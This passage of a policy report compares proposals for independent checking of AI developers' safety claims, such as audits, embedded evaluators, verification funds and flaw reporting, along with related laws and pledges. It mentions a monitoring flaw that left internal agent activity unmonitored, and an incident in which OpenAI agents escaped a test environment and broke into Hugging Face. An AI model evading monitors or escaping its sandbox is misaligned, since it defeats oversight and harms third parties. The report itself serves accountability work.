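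| AAL-3 | Years, possibly several million dollars a year | Examine any model, process or decision | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, possibly several million dollars a year | Verify hardware and logs, and inspect without warning | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all leading developers. At that level, the auditor runs new tests but largely accepts the developer's own statements without verifying them, so the developer's published rate could go unchecked. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors start repeating the developer's tests. They consider the top two levels impractical for now.

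Repeating a sample is a good way to discourage cherry-picking, but a small sample can easily miss a bad result. Suppose a system card reports 40 robustness tests, two of them badly wrong, and the auditor repeats ten chosen at random. Both bad results escape if they are among the 30 that the auditor leaves out, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (30 × 29) / (40 × 39) ≈ 44%.

An auditor should probably repeat the results that matter most to customers, such as an attack success rate of zero, plus a few others chosen at random. The company shouldn't know in advance which results the auditor will repeat.

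Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their work well enough for another auditor with the same access to repeat the main steps. The company's board and executives would receive the full report, but the public might see only a summary that the company publishes and the auditor confirms is fair.

### Evaluators inside the company

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue for giving independent evaluators roughly the access of an employee, usually in the developer's own offices. In one of two early trials they describe, one person from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting caused the monitoring system to mislabel an agent's activity and leave it unmonitored. An outsider would have been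 unlikely to find this flaw without knowing how Anthropic's systems were built.

The second trial followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They couldn't question the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the two groups' report, except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

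Neither trial re-measured a published attack success rate. Charnock and colleagues concentrate on how developers control the AI they use internally, and leave out pre-release tests of finished models because evaluators can usually run those through an API. That is sensible, because checking a jailbreak rate requires the attacks, the judge and the right version of the model more than it requires working on site. But an embedded evaluator could read the developer's test records and notice that an impressive figure came from weak attacks, or that the test skipped part of the system.

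Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed public report at least every three months. The evaluator would have the final say over its content, and the developer would have only a narrow right to redact sensitive material. They also discuss exit clauses, which let a developer stop publication altogether. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would allow the selective reporting that outside checks are meant to prevent.

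### A fund that chooses the evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluators who work inside AI companies will end up answering questions the companies set. They prefer independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that test a particular system for a particular use. Under their proposal, companies would have to pay into a common fund. The fund's administrator would choose the evaluator and pay it for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever it found.

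Part of the fund would be a protected reserve for replications, retests and incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. No other proposal here has a budget specifically for repeating somebody else's test. Researchers get little credit for such work, and the reserve would help with that obstacle, which better access can't remove.

If a company refused to share something, an arbitrator would decide whether the evaluator needed it. An evaluator who still couldn't get enough information could report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so a company couldn't pass by withholding information. The public would receive a statement of what the evaluator tested, the result and its limits, while the company and an oversight body would get the full report.

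Kalkar and colleagues would also limit each finding to the version and use that the evaluator tested. A good result for the bookshop's chatbot would therefore not count as an official finding about the same model in a bank. The plan's main weakness is that it needs an administrator, an arbitrator and several other bodies, most of which don't exist yet.

### Reports from people nobody hired

FLARE-AI, the reporting system built by Longpre and colleagues, is for people who find a flaw on their own. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while designing it. The system has six required questions, and further ones appear depending on the answers. Reporters can stay anonymous, and they can send one standard report to several developers and security organisations or download it and decide later.

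A FLARE-AI report gives the recipient something to check, but not an attack success rate. Still, if several people report that an attack works on a model whose developer advertises a rate of zero, the developer should explain the discrepancy.

These are the arrangements for money, access and publication under each proposal:

| Proposal | Who pays | Who grants access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
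| Assurance-level audits | Undecided, but not the audited company at AAL-3 | The company, in more depth at higher levels | The company publishes a summary, and the auditor confirms that it is fair |
| Embedded assessments | Undecided, but pay must not depend on the findings | The developer, under a contract agreed in advance | The evaluator, apart from narrow redactions |
| Independent verification organisations | Companies, through a compulsory fund | The company, with an arbitrator for disputes | Fixed rules on who receives which findings |
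| FLARE-AI | It pays for no testing | Reporters use the access they already have | The reporter chooses who receives the report |

### What companies have promised

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised an outside team continuing access to the company, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. He said Anthropic could redact sensitive information but could not redact findings just because they were unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees.

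Within days, Anthropic announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with the consulting firm Accenture. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing findings soon began to threaten the evaluators' independence. They also criticise Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" as vague, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove that the company had broken it. OpenAI named its first evaluators in November. As Charnock and colleagues describe them, the pledges cover access but don't commit either company to having its published attack success rates repeated.

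On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary. An auditor could confirm that a company has the right controls and committee without testing any of its models against attacks.

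### What the law requires

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate outside evaluators of AI. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organisations that can demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, but as Kalkar and colleagues point out, it doesn't require any developer to use one. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. These laws may help a buyer find a competent evaluator, but a developer could comply with both without giving outsiders access to its tests.

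Illinois goes further by requiring large AI developers, under SB 315, to hire an independent auditor every year starting in 2028. Charnock and colleagues quote the requirement as "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", which is narrower than Kalkar and colleagues' description of it as an audit of catastrophic risk assessments. One of the Section's requirements is that developers publish a framework describing, among other things, how they use third parties to assess whether their protections against catastrophic risks work.

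Suppose a developer commits in its framework to testing its safeguards against jailbreaks before every release. An auditor could read the framework, find the dated test report, interview the person who signed it and conclude that the developer complied. This audit might expose a test that never took place. But the auditor could approve the procedure without repeating any tests, even if the developer had used weak attacks and a bad judge.

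The European Union has the most direct rules. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing, but they can do this testing themselves. Signatories to the accompanying Code of Practice must also ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations".

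The Code therefore requires an outsider to test the model, which goes further than the quoted Illinois wording. But signing is voluntary, and Meta and the Chinese developers hadn't signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. The duty also depends on whether the developer can find qualified evaluators. Those evaluators may run entirely new tests, which could reveal a weakness but wouldn't show whether the developer's published rate was right.

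Congress is considering a stricter rule, the FRONTIER AI Act, which would require very large developers to undergo an assessment by a licensed organisation every six months. If lawmakers want someone to check robustness figures, they should say so explicitly, for example by requiring the auditor to repeat a random sample of the developer's tests and publish both sets of rates.

### Objections to outside checking

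Auditors may go easy on companies they depend on, a problem known as capture. In other industries, regulators start to worry when one client provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. Brundage and colleagues concede that those limits may be too strict for AI, because there are so few leading developers. An evaluator with five equal clients would get 20% of its income from each. Paying evaluators from a common fund would make them less dependent on each client's fees, but they might still go easy on a company where they have friends or hope to work.

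Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest rotating evaluators and making them wait before joining a company they have assessed, as some American bank examiners must. With rotation, though, each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from scratch. These measures don't make an evaluator perfectly independent, but they are still better than having the developer check itself.

A million-dollar audit is expensive for a small developer, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some start-ups might abandon products rather than pay for one. Skilled people are also scarce. In January 2026, the specialised non-profits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the most advanced AI. If every developer wanted a thorough audit at once, auditors would either turn some away or do the work badly.

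Much of the checking described here doesn't need a full audit. Filling in the minimum record takes little time, and running a new judge over old transcripts costs far less than repeating the attacks. Lawmakers could also scale fees to company size and reserve the expensive audits for systems that could do the most harm. Weak controls are expensive too. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident slowed its model development and caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

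An evaluator who sees working jailbreaks or a developer's trade secrets might lose them, sell them or take them to a competitor. Company laptops, supervised rooms and checks on what leaves the building reduce this danger. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who must wait before joining a competitor may be a smaller risk than an employee who can move there directly.

Disclosure in court is harder to prevent. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the company to hand over a report by its own security consultant. Developers may therefore hesitate to let anyone write down their weaknesses. Evaluators can agree to warn the developer and ask the court for confidentiality, but they can't promise the court will grant it. But if strict secrecy gives the developer control of an evaluator's notes, the evaluator may be unable to prove an unwelcome finding.

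Once a test decides who gets a licence or a contract, developers will work to pass it, whether or not their models become safer. Audits can likewise become paperwork that everybody has learned to fill in. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping an audit's goals stable while letting auditors change their methods and keep some of them private. For robustness, this could mean recording each evaluation in a fixed format but using fresh attacks each time, with a few old ones kept for comparison.

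Evaluators need testing as well. Kalkar and colleagues borrow an idea from forensic laboratories, where examiners sometimes receive a made-up case among their ordinary work without knowing which one it is. A red team could likewise receive a chatbot with a planted weakness. If the team reported that it found no problems, its clients would have reason to trust its other clean reports less.
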